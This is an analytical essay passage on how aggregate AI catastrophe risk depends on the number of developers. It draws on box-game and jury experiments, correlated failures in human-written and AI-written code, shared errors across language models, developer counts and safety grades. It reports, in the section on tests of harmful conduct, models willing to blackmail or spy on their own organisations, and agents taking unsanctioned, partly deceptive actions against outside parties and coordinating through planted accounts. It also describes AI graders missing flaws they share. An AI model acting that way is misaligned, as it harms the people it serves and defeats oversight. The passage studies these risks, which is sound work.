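Baldava also approximated how the participants had behaved. With three players and a prize of one cent, the average threshold was about 76%, and each additional player raised it by only a fortieth of a percentage point. Individual thresholds varied around the average with a standard deviation of 13.5 points. These are his approximations to the data, so the results that follow from them are only rough:

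| Players | Participants' average threshold | Best threshold | Participants open B when A is right | Same error at the best threshold | Participants open the right box | Right box at the best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 76% | 74% | 21% | 19% | 79% | 82% |
| 5 | 76% | 82% | 32% | 16% | 80% | 86% |
| 10 | 76% | 89% | 54% | 12% | 73% | 89% |
| 40 | 77% | 96% | 95% | 6% | 53% | 95% |

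Groups of three do almost as well as they could. The average threshold of 76% is far above the 50% that would be right for someone deciding alone, so most participants were not simply acting on whatever looked better. Their mistake was using nearly the same threshold in a group of 40 as in a group of three.

In a group of ten, a player who just meets the average threshold thinks B is 76% likely to be right. But if the other nine use the same threshold and all hold back, the chance that B is right is only about 4%. With ten or more players, the group would do better to pick one member at random and let that person follow any signal, since a single signal is right 75% of the time on average.

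The last column shows that larger groups do better when everyone uses the best threshold. This is because some signals are nearly certain. Among 40 players, somebody will probably have an almost perfect signal, and everybody else can wait for that person to act. In the earlier example, where no signal was more than 75% reliable, large groups of rational actors were still wrong about 31% of the time. Developers judging whether a new AI system is safe are closer to that example, because none of them is likely to have near-certain evidence.

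### The fear of being the only one to blame

Responsibility aversion, the reluctance to take sole responsibility, may be a natural defence against the curse. Lewis and colleagues found that it reduced excessive imposing when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

The box game suggests why both conditions matter. According to Baldava's approximation, raising the prize from one cent to one dollar increased the average threshold by 4.4 points at any group size. The prize should make no difference to a player who wants only to find the right box, because the two mistakes cost the same. But the extra caution can still help by accident. With a dollar at stake, the average threshold is about 80%, which is between the best thresholds for four players (79%) and five players (82%). For 40 players, the average rises only to 81%, although the best threshold is 96%, and the group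 still opens B wrongly 88% of the time.

Responsibility aversion therefore seems to add a roughly fixed amount of caution, while the amount a group needs rises with its size. In this game, the extra caution stops being enough at a group size between three and ten, which is Krueger's range for the number of frontier AI developers. This isn't a forecast for AI, because a one-dollar prize is a poor model of a catastrophe. But the mismatch would remain in any setting where people are more cautious about high stakes and don't adjust to the number of others who can act.

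Differences between players lead to more mistakes even when their average threshold is about right. With five players and a dollar at stake, the average is close to the best threshold, but the players open B wrongly 25% of the time instead of 16%. The least cautious players decide for the group, however cautious the others are. Some of the variation may be noise in how participants answered, but developers presumably differ in caution too.

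AI developers may also not meet the second condition, knowing that the stakes are high. In the failure that Critch and Krueger call unrecognised prepotence, a team doesn't realise how powerful its system is, so it has no special reason to fear the blame. A team that does understand the danger may still expect a rival to deploy a similar system within months, and can then tell itself that it would not be solely responsible. More developers make that excuse more plausible, so responsibility aversion could weaken as the field grows, as well as becoming less adequate.

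Even when fear of blame stops people from acting too readily, it can make them too cautious. With three players and a dollar at stake, the average threshold is higher than the best one. As a result, when the reward is in box B, the group leaves it there 28% of the time, compared with 17% at the best threshold. In AI, the equivalent mistake would be to withhold a safe and useful system, such as one that helps defenders find flaws in their software.

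Most people would accept many such mistakes to avoid a catastrophe, and the box game can be adjusted to reflect this. If wrongly opening B were ten times as bad as wrongly leaving it shut, the best threshold would be 91% for a lone player, 94% for five players and 98% for 40. Most of the caution needed then comes from the severity of the harm, and much less from the number of players. People who correctly judged how much worse one mistake was than the other would therefore be partly protected, even if they never thought about how many others could act.

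### Do people learn from what others would have done?

People might hold back in these games because they fear the blame, or because they reason that if their choice matters, the others must have seen something worse. The second reason is more useful because it makes people more cautious as the group grows. Participants in the box game mostly failed to make this adjustment.

*Cursed Beliefs with Common-Value Public Goods* (Cox 2014) tested this kind of reasoning with groups of five. Each player received a private signal about the value of a joint project and chose whether to contribute to it. The project went ahead only if at least four contributed. Otherwise, contributors got their money back, so they did not risk paying for nothing. Players who did not contribute could not share in the benefits, which removed the temptation to let others pay.

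In this game, a player's contribution counts only if at least three others contribute, which they mostly do when their own signals are good. Players should therefore be more willing to join than their own signals alone would justify. Cox compared this with a version in which the project went ahead only if no more than two people contributed. In that version, a player's contribution counts only when few others want to join, which is a sign that the project is bad, as in the curse. In a third version, each player's signal concerned only that player's private benefit, so players could learn nothing useful from others' choices.

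The participants behaved much alike in all three versions, although players who reasoned correctly would have behaved very differently from one version to the next. Cox could not distinguish the participants' behaviour in the first version from their behaviour in the third, where there was nothing to infer. He concluded that they had completely failed to adjust their beliefs in the right direction. This failure doesn't fully explain their mistakes, because they also departed from the best strategy in the third version.

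Auctions provide similar evidence. Cox recounts that participants in many laboratory auctions have fallen for the winner's curse and made low or negative profits. Participants in an experiment on company takeovers also made the opposite mistake, passing up good deals when the situation should have made them more optimistic. People seem to neglect this kind of information whether it favors acting or holding back, so a taste for action doesn't fully explain their mistakes.

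Cox's first version also resembles an agreement that takes effect only when enough developers sign. A developer that doubts such an agreement should remember that its signature will matter only if most of the others have judged the agreement worthwhile. Developers that neglect this, as Cox's participants did, will sign too rarely. A real safety agreement would be harder to achieve than Cox's project, because companies that refused to sign would still benefit from the reduced danger.

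Jury experiments, such as the one in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, give a more favourable picture of people's reasoning. *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2016) used a similar design. Groups chose between the status quo (Red) and a reform (Blue). Each member saw a red or blue signal and voted without talking to the others, and all of them earned a reward if the group chose correctly.

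Under the unanimity rule, a single vote against Blue keeps the status quo. A member with a red signal should sometimes vote for Blue anyway, because a vote against it matters only if everyone else has voted for it. Bouton and colleagues found that the theory predicted behaviour fairly well overall, but in some cases some people seemed to be voting strategically and others just following their signals.

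This is hard to reconcile with Cox's result. The inference may be easier in a jury. A juror only has to think "everyone else disagrees with me", whereas Cox's players had to work out what several contributions implied about an average. Jurors may also vote with the majority to avoid being solely responsible for blocking it. If so, voting against their own signal is only weak evidence that they reasoned strategically. Changing the size of the group would help to separate strategic reasoning from fear of blame, since people who reason strategically should become more cautious as the group grows. In the box game, thresholds were flat across group sizes, which suggests that people were not reasoning strategically.

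The order of events also matters. In the studies of charitable giving and similar decisions that Cox reviews, people who had little information did respond to what a better-informed person had just done. People apparently find it easier to learn from a choice they have seen than from one they have to imagine. AI developers often see each other's choices. If one publicly withholds a model and explains why, its rivals don't have to imagine what its restraint means. But if it shelves the model quietly, they can only imagine that choice, as the players in the box game had to.

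### Rules that let people object without blocking

Bouton and colleagues also tested a rule that requires less reasoning. Members could vote for the reform, vote against it or veto it. The reform passed if a majority voted for it and nobody vetoed it. When red and blue signals were equally informative, groups under this rule made about a third as many mistakes as groups under unanimity, and did as well as groups using a simple majority vote. Most of the improvement over unanimity came from rejecting fewer good reforms. When red signals were much more informative than blue ones, the veto rule and unanimity did about equally well, and both did far better than a simple majority.

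The veto rule lets someone with mild doubts express them without blocking a proposal, while someone with strong evidence can still block it. Under unanimity, a mild doubt and a decisive objection look the same. Developers that had to approve each other's most dangerous deployments could use such a rule, with an ordinary vote against for weak concerns and a veto for a failed safety test. However, even a few people misusing the veto can completely change the outcome. Bouton and colleagues also found that relabelling the options under an otherwise identical rule changed how people voted, so the wording of such a procedure would need testing.

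In the unilateralist's curse, the single player has the power to act rather than to block. The corresponding remedy would let an enthusiastic developer argue for deployment without deploying. But the experiment's rules make a veto binding on everyone, whereas a developer that loses an informal vote can still deploy.

### From players to companies

In all these experiments, individuals made the decisions. At a company, several people usually have to agree before it deploys a system. If they form their opinions separately, their combined estimate should contain less random error than one person's. But they also share responsibility for the decision, so each may feel less of the reluctance that restrained players in small groups. A company also has an advantage over a participant who plays for an hour, because it can hire people to look for its mistakes and learn from repeated decisions, though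 it can't learn this way from a catastrophe that happens only once.

The participants in the scenario studies were more like the people who would face such decisions, since they included AI researchers, but their answers about hypothetical events had no real consequences. The games paid real money, but only tiny amounts. People making the actual decision may be more careful or more tempted.

The largest difference is motive. The experimenters gave everyone the same goal so that they could study errors of judgement separately from conflicts of interest. In the box game, nobody earns more by being the one who imposes B, and nobody loses customers by waiting. The table therefore shows the mistakes a group makes without any pressure to race. These games can't settle whether additional rivals make each developer less careful, a question on which Armstrong's and Polborn's models give different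 answers. To settle that, an experiment would have to pay the winner a bonus, make everyone lose after a disaster, and vary the number of players.

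## Tests of whether separately built systems fail together

The earlier tables show how much depends on the share of developers' risk that has a common cause, but they assume a value for that share. Software engineers have tried to measure this kind of dependence since the 1980s, when some hoped to make programs safer through N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run at once, and a majority vote decides the output. If the versions fail independently, two of them will rarely be wrong on the same input, and the vote will correct nearly every mistake.

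### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a program for a hypothetical anti-missile system. The program reads a set of radar points, checks fifteen conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given size, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students all worked from the same specification and agreed not to discuss it. Each version had to pass 200 random test cases, a different 200 for each so that the screening would not remove the same faults from all of them.

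Knight and Leveson then ran every version on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program. The versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average version failed on about 700 inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed on the same input about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, including two inputs on which eight versions failed together.

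Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the program's limited precision. Others forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. About half of all the faults appeared in two or more programs, and programs from both universities contained the shared ones.

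The equivalent of aggregate risk in this experiment is the chance that at least one version fails. This happened on about 16,500 of the million inputs, compared with about 18,800 if failures had been independent. Dependence lowered that chance by only an eighth, but it made joint failures ten times as common. The reduction was small partly because one version accounted for half of all the failures. Among AI developers, dependence of this kind would hardly reduce the aggregate risk, but it would badly weaken containment.

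### What the critics said

Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis, one of the originators of N-version programming, and his former students. They argued that the student programmers had worked casually, that 200 test cases were too few, and that experiments at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) had produced different results.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. The UCLA study that supposedly contradicted them had counted identical faults, but two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. A NASA-led team that included one of the critics later tested 20 programs from four universities and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

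The reply is convincing on the narrow question of independence. The original claim was also narrow, covering one short program written mostly by people with less than a year of experience outside their degrees. Knight and Leveson said only that calculations based on independence could exaggerate the benefits of N-version programming, not that it was useless.

In the disputed UCLA study, the programmers removed 82 faults before the programs were accepted, and only one pair of these was identical. Later checks found eleven more faults, again with one identical pair, so the share of faults that matched another rose from 2% to 18%. These numbers are tiny, but there is a plausible reason for the rise. A mistake that comes naturally to programmers will also come naturally to the people who write the tests, so testing would remove the mistakes only one programmer made and leave the shared ones.

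### The same experiment with AI programmers

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents, which are language models with tools for writing and running code. They tried 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200-case screening.

| | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
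|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per million inputs | 702 | 387 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Expected number if independent | 126 | 115 |

The AI programs were more reliable, but they still failed together almost four times as often as independent programs would have. Of the 210 pairs among the 21 versions that failed at least once, 121 failed on exactly the same inputs, and in 87 of those the two versions came from different coding tools. The usual cause was a geometry error that many agents made, computing the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

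Ron and colleagues found that voting still helped, because it removed all but the common mistakes. Across every possible group of three versions, the average group failed 131 times in a million and the worst group failed 419 times, compared with 10,469 times for the worst single version.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models solve 224 contest-style programming problems. A vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When one model wrote all the programs, the figure was below 30%. Using different models therefore made failures somewhat more independent.

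### When language models are wrong

Programs are a special case, and most evidence on language models comes from multiple-choice tests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong option on questions they both got wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, the average was 60%, while random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. Among 349 models on another, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

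Two models from the same company agreed more often, by 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average also agreed more often, by about 13 points on the first leaderboard, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for shared companies, and by 5 points on the second. A shared architecture (the basic design of the network) added 8 points on the second leaderboard.

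Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend with a different measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Two accurate models agree on many questions because both are right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy, then divides the difference by the largest value it could take. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. Independent models would agree on 65% of them. If these two agree on 80%, the score is (0.80 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.4, on a scale where 0 means independence and 1 means identical answers. The full version also uses the probability that each model gives to every option.

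In 130 models, this score rose with capability, although Goel and colleagues compared each model only with models from other developers.

One objection is that strong models only miss difficult questions, and a difficult question may have one especially tempting wrong answer, which two models could choose without having anything else in common. Kim and colleagues concede that their measure treats all wrong options alike. Goel and colleagues found only a slight effect of difficulty. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses other models' answers to estimate how tempting each wrong option is, and counts only the agreement beyond what this would explain. For predicting joint failures, though, it matters little whether the models share a flaw or the question has a tempting wrong answer.

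Later work covers other kinds of task:

| Task | Finding |
|---|---|
| Legal questions | Models that erred chose the same wrong option 87% of the time |
| Forecasts of 568 events | Errors of three companies' models had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 |
| Rough numerical estimates | Errors of different small models had a correlation of 0.59 |

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. A majority vote of the models got 84% of the questions right, while the best single model got over 90%. Yet all 15 were wrong together on only about 2% of the questions.

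*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which reports the forecasting result, contrasts it with typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. This probably overstates the difference, because the human figures come from other research and a surprising event makes all sensible forecasters wrong in the same direction. The study of numerical estimates, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), found no clear difference between models from the same family and models from different families.

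All these figures describe pairs of systems, and they aren't enough to work out how often every system fails at once. If three systems are each wrong half the time, and any two of them fail independently, all three could be wrong together on a quarter of the questions or on none. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) measured joint failures directly for 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, although a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. Seventeen problems are not many, and an error in the answer key would also look like a universal failure. Still, extrapolating from pairs of developers to the whole industry could easily underestimate the chance that everyone fails together.

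### Where the dependence comes from

According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), the fact that two models come from different companies is weak evidence that they are independent, because the way companies build models can make them alike. Companies train on much of the same public text, so their models can all absorb the same error or omission. Some companies start from the same base model, a general model that a developer then adapts, and any flaw in it can pass to every model adapted from it. Some train a model on another model's output, a practice called distillation, which can copy mistakes along with skills. Companies also evaluate their models with the same tests, so if one company misses a flaw, the others are likely to miss it too.

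Outsiders often can't see these links. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both missed. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

Training methods may also contribute. Goel and colleagues report that the rise in similarity with capability was stronger in instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow requests. Copying within a company can't explain this trend, because the study compared only models from different developers, partly to limit the effect of distillation. Goel and colleagues also suggest that switching to a different network architecture may not be enough to restore variety.

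Systems can fail together even with nothing in common except the task. Suppose programmers who have never met each write a program that fails on 10% of the hardest 1% of inputs, and never on the rest. Each program then fails on 0.1% of inputs overall. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on one input in a million, but they actually do so on 100 in a million. More variety in data and methods wouldn't help much. If aligning a general AI system is hard in some particular way, developers who share no code, data or staff might all get that part wrong.

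### Tests of harmful conduct

Wrong answers are at most a proxy for misalignment, so tests of how models behave are more relevant. In 2025 Anthropic tested models from several companies in scenarios that gave them autonomy and put obstacles in the way of their goals. According to an extract in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), models from every major provider tested were at least somewhat willing to harm the organisation they were supposed to serve, for instance through blackmail or espionage. Anthropic said at the time it knew of no such case outside tests.

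This is evidence of a shared tendency, but a model would show "at least some willingness" whether it misbehaved in one trial out of a hundred or in ninety. The developers of these models may therefore still differ enormously in per-developer risk. One company also designed all the scenarios, and scenarios that are good at provoking one model may also provoke others.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a less artificial case in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. The testers had left internet access open and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full abilities. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned action, including attempted deception, against real people or organisations outside the exercise. AISI counted 19 such actions and found no resulting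 harm.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The nine runs are weaker evidence of a difference between developers than they first appear, because they were not independent. If they had been, and the first two models were equally prone to such conduct, a split this lopsided against Mythos 5 would occur less than 2% of the time. But one agent left public messages and reusable accounts for other agents, and later agents found and used them. Most of the actions belonged to a single sustained effort, so the runs are closer to one failure that led to several others than to nine separate failures.

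Some prompts also led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could not solve the task within its limits. The comparison is fair only if every model received such prompts in a similar proportion of its runs, though AISI notes that agents sometimes misbehaved even with correct instructions. Mythos 5 might simply have been more persistent or more capable than the other models. The five models that never misbehaved had about nine runs each on average, and a model that misbehaves in 10% of runs would still have a 39% chance of completing nine without misbehaving.

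The exercise is only weak evidence that one developer's model is worse than another's. It is better evidence for two other sources of dependence between the models' failures. The testers' choices gave every model the same incentive to misbehave, and the agents influenced one another, much as *Safety Cases* warned that misbehaving systems might.

### From wrong answers to catastrophes

None of these measurements gives the correlation between catastrophic failures. A model that gets a geometry problem wrong lacks a skill or a fact, whereas a misaligned model may know what its developer wants and pursue something else. Two models could therefore miss all the same questions and have different goals, or have different knowledge but have learned the same bad goal from the same training method.

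Experimenters also give every system the same input and look for joint failures, but deployed systems face different situations on different days. In the 1986 experiment, joint failures occurred on only about one input in 800, yet 21 of the 27 versions failed at least once in the million inputs. A fault that several AI systems share might likewise cause one of them to fail months before the others. That would leave time for a warning, unless the first failure was already a catastrophe or something triggered the fault in all the systems at once.

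Errors on tests are also common, while catastrophic failures would have to be rare, and the correlation may differ between the two. The UCLA faults and the mathematics problems that none of the 67 models solved suggest that the correlation could be higher for failures that testing misses. Differences between developers in security and caution could make it lower. Nobody has enough data on rare failures to say which effect is stronger.

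The number of independent models that a correlated group is equivalent to depends on what is being calculated. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* calculates that, with a correlation of 0.59, the average of 30 models' estimates is only about as good as the average of 1.65 independent ones. This does not mean that 30 developers carry the risk of only 1.65. In the earlier example of 20 developers with a 10% risk each, half of it shared, any two developers' failures have a correlation of 0.47. The 20 are equivalent to two independent developers under the averaging formula, but to eleven when calculating the chance that at least one fails.

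Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation comes closer to the second kind of count. Twenty firms each used a language model to choose the top quarter of applicants for interview. If the firms had chosen independently, only 0.3% of applicants would have been rejected by all twenty. About 20% were, which is the share expected with only five or six independent firms. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so the figure overstates how often the models made the same mistakes.

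These results matter most for containment, because developers increasingly use one AI model to check another. When Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' answers, each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. All nine graders that Goel and colleagues tested gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after adjusting for accuracy. A developer that has a rival's model inspect its system before deployment will therefore catch many ordinary flaws, but is least likely to catch those that both companies' models share.

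## How many developers there are and how much they differ

The examples so far have used between two and five hundred developers. Published counts vary even more, from a handful to tens of thousands, because they differ in what an organisation must want or be able to do to count as a developer.

### Projects that aim at general AI

The oldest counts cover projects that set out to build general AI. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017), published for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, was the first. Menchaca, who used its data for case studies of American and Chinese projects, gives its total as 45. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72 active projects. The 60% increase isn't a reliable measure of the field's growth, because the institute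 had also improved its method and could find projects that the first survey missed.

The 2020 survey relied on published information, and Baum warned that the projects might differ from their public descriptions. For instance, most of the corporate projects did not state profit as a goal, though many presumably seek it.

Either number would be a poor value for N. A small, ambitious project with little hardware has almost no chance of building general AI, so its per-developer risk is close to zero however careless it is. A company that could build general AI might never announce the goal, so a survey of stated aims could miss it.

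### Models above a threshold

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, counts developers by the scale of the models they have trained. It measures scale by estimating how many arithmetic operations it took to train each model. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, took about 2 × 10^25, and Epoch treats any model that took at least 10^25 as being at GPT-4's scale. The European Union's AI Act uses the same threshold to identify models that pose "systemic risks".

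Epoch's list, which runs to mid-2025, has 33 such models from 12 developers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic trained 19 of them. Another 22 models probably fall short, but Epoch could not rule them out. Moving the threshold changes the picture completely:

| Operations used in training | What passes the threshold |
|---|---|
| 10^23 | 127 models by 2024, and probably 94 more |
| 10^25 | 33 models, from 12 developers |
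| 2 × 10^25 | Models from 8 of those 12 developers |
| 10^26 | Models from 2 developers, or up to 4 |

The top row comes from Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024), which found only two models of that size in 2017. The bottom row is uncertain because Epoch gives no figure for eight of the 33 models, all of them from OpenAI or Google. Many of the other figures are rough because Epoch often inferred the amount of computation from test scores when a company had disclosed too little. When Epoch tried this on models whose true figure it knew, it was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average.

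Computation is also an imperfect guide to ability. Neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba has a model among the 33, yet the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) includes both among its nine leading companies. As methods improve, developers need less computation to reach a given ability, and hardware also gets cheaper. Epoch AI therefore expects any fixed threshold to cover many models unless regulators keep raising it.

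Few companies can afford to train the most advanced models. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, these models cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and spending on the largest training runs grows 2.4-fold each year. Between September 2024 and October 2025, every reasoning model that set a new record on Epoch AI's index of general ability came from OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

But the leaders are close together. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top place on that index has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that the median model held it for about seven weeks. A company's lead can last longer, because companies sometimes overtake their own models. Even so, a lead of a few months gives the first general AI little time to settle the outcome before others appear, unless it improves extremely fast.

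### A few months behind

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with suitable hardware can then download, run and change the model. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best of these open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The gap in ability is about the same as that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate put the lag at three months. The lag also varies by task, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

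If the lag stays this short, the number of frontier companies is a good value for N only for a few months after a dangerous capability appears. Suppose five companies develop such a capability, an open-weight model matches it four months later, and 500 organisations then run that model. If each company and organisation has a 0.1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is about 0.2% over the first four months and about 28% over the next eight.

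That example exaggerates the danger by treating organisations that download a model as if they had trained it themselves. A company that trains a system from scratch makes its own attempt at alignment, which can fail in a different way from other companies' attempts. An organisation that only runs a copy gets a system with the same goals as the original. It adds to the risk through what it allows the copy to do and how closely it monitors it.

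Suppose there is a 5% chance that an open-weight model has a dangerous hidden goal. If it does, each of 1,000 users has a 0.1% chance of giving it the opportunity to cause a catastrophe. The total risk is 3.2%, and adding more users cannot raise it above 5%.

Users who modify the model are more like separate developers, because further training can remove safety measures or introduce new faults. If 1,000 such users each have an independent 0.01% chance of creating a catastrophic fault, the chance that at least one does is about 9.5%, and it approaches 100% as the number of users grows. Any flaw in the shared base model would add to this risk.

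Epoch's count of 33 leaves out people who make variants of existing models. It includes Meta's Llama 3.1 405B once, however many variants other people have made. That is sensible for a list of large training runs, but the number of people able to release a dangerous variant could be far higher than 33.

### Could tens of thousands train one from scratch?

The cost of training currently limits the number of developers. A fast gaming graphics card performs roughly 10^14 operations a second, so it would take about 3,000 years to reach Epoch's GPT-4 threshold. Byrnes thinks this barrier will disappear. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he predicts that general AI will come from a new kind of algorithm, closer to the human brain than to today's language models. He guesses that roughly one gaming card will be enough to train and run such a system. He expects that once people know the method, tens of thousands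 of actors around the world will be able to train a superintelligent system from scratch.

Byrnes bases his argument on the human brain. Its design must be simple enough to fit in the genome, and evolution had little time to change it after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with this one design invented farming, computers and rockets. Byrnes regards the cortex, the brain's outer layer, as more or less a single learning algorithm running on about 100 million similar units. If he is right, a fairly simple algorithm for general intelligence already exists, and somebody may work it out.

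The estimate of one gaming card is less secure. It depends on Byrnes's opinions about which calculations the brain performs, and he defends it mainly by pointing to his earlier post, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). That post is mainly about the computing power needed to run, rather than train, a human-level system after its developers had spent a few years making it more efficient.

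The main objection, which Byrnes associates with Christiano, is that somebody would already have found such a valuable algorithm. A more careful version is that partly working forms of the algorithm would appear first and be useful for something. Companies would notice, invest heavily and improve them step by step. The first general AI would then come from a large organisation with a lot of hardware, even if cheap versions followed.

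Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with so much profit to be made, though he offers a few examples of simple ideas that came surprisingly late, such as wheels on suitcases. He also denies that partly working versions would be useful. Language models become capable quickly because they imitate human writing. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, so it would do little of interest until it was nearly finished. He thinks superintelligence might then take 30 person-years of research or less.

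The brain is good evidence that an efficient algorithm is possible, but the first version could still be very wasteful. Byrnes answers that researchers will make the algorithm efficient early on, because nobody wants to wait a year for a training run they could shorten to weeks. This is plausible for researchers with small budgets, but a company with a huge data centre could get results from a wasteful version first.

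His forecast also assumes that language models never become superintelligent. He says he won't argue for this belief, and the models have kept improving quickly since he wrote. If they become superintelligent first, general AI will begin with the few companies that can afford the largest training runs.

If Byrnes is right and there are 20,000 developers, each would have to keep its risk to about one in two million for the aggregate risk to stay at 1%, a target that looks hopeless. This assumes that later developers matter, which his own scenario makes doubtful. He expects the new kind of AI to go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent in two years at most, and he sees no way to prevent some system from gaining the power to crush all its competitors. The number of developers would then matter mostly because any of them could be first, including people no regulator was watching.

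### Grades for developers' safety

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes an index that is the best-known comparison of how careful developers are. Seven outside experts graded nine companies for the July 2026 edition. Most are academics in machine learning or governance, including Krueger. They used evidence available up to 3 June, mainly the companies' own publications, but also test results, news reports and a questionnaire that five of the companies returned. The grades cover six areas of safety practice. Not every expert graded every area, and each decided how to weigh the evidence. A company's overall score is its average across the areas on the American scale, where an A is worth 4 and an F is worth 0.

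| Company | Overall grade | Score | Grade for existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

The last column is the most relevant, since it covers companies' plans and research for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities. The companies differ less on this than they do overall, because none of them does well. The panel found that even the top three had no explicit strategy.

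Nobody can convert these grades into values of p. Anthropic's score is eight times Mistral's, but that doesn't make Mistral eight times as likely to cause a catastrophe. The grades measure precautions, while p also depends on how powerful a company's systems are. A careless company with a weak system may pose less risk than a fairly careful one with the strongest system.

A more basic objection is that companies' published policies are a poor measure of what they do. The Institute accepts much of this and calls stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". It can't verify what companies report, and it often can't tell a secretive company from a careless one. It has almost no information on how well companies protect their model weights from theft. Such theft is one route to what Critch and Krueger call involuntary deployment. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026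 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the scores don't certify how safely any model performs in use.

Some of the evidence shows how much a developer's conduct can differ from its policy. The panel thought Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable, but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stops a former employee from criticising it. OpenAI has strong outside testing, but disclosed that the testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. Anthropic has the best grade, but its Mythos 5 misbehaved most often in AISI's exercise. That result is only weak evidence that the models differ.

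Besides policy, the panel graded companies on harms that have already occurred, using safety tests and reported incidents. Grades in this area, one of six, still range from B− for Anthropic to F for xAI and Mistral, so the differences between companies don't come only from how much they publish.

It is harder to judge how much of the spread is noise. The Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see whether the experts disagreed with each other more than the companies differed. Rankings can also change quickly. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in about half a year, but it also didn't return the questionnaire, for the first time, so its conduct may have changed less than its rank.

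The index gives some support to the idea that a developer's care depends on its rivals. The panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development at dangerous levels of capability, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted this as a voluntary system starting to erode before governments have replaced it with anything durable.

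The index covers only leading companies. Five of the twelve developers on Epoch's list (Aramco, ByteDance, Huawei, Inflection and NVIDIA) have no grade, and neither do the many people who modify open-weight models. If one careless developer accounts for most of the total risk, that developer could easily be ungraded.

### Expert estimates of the total

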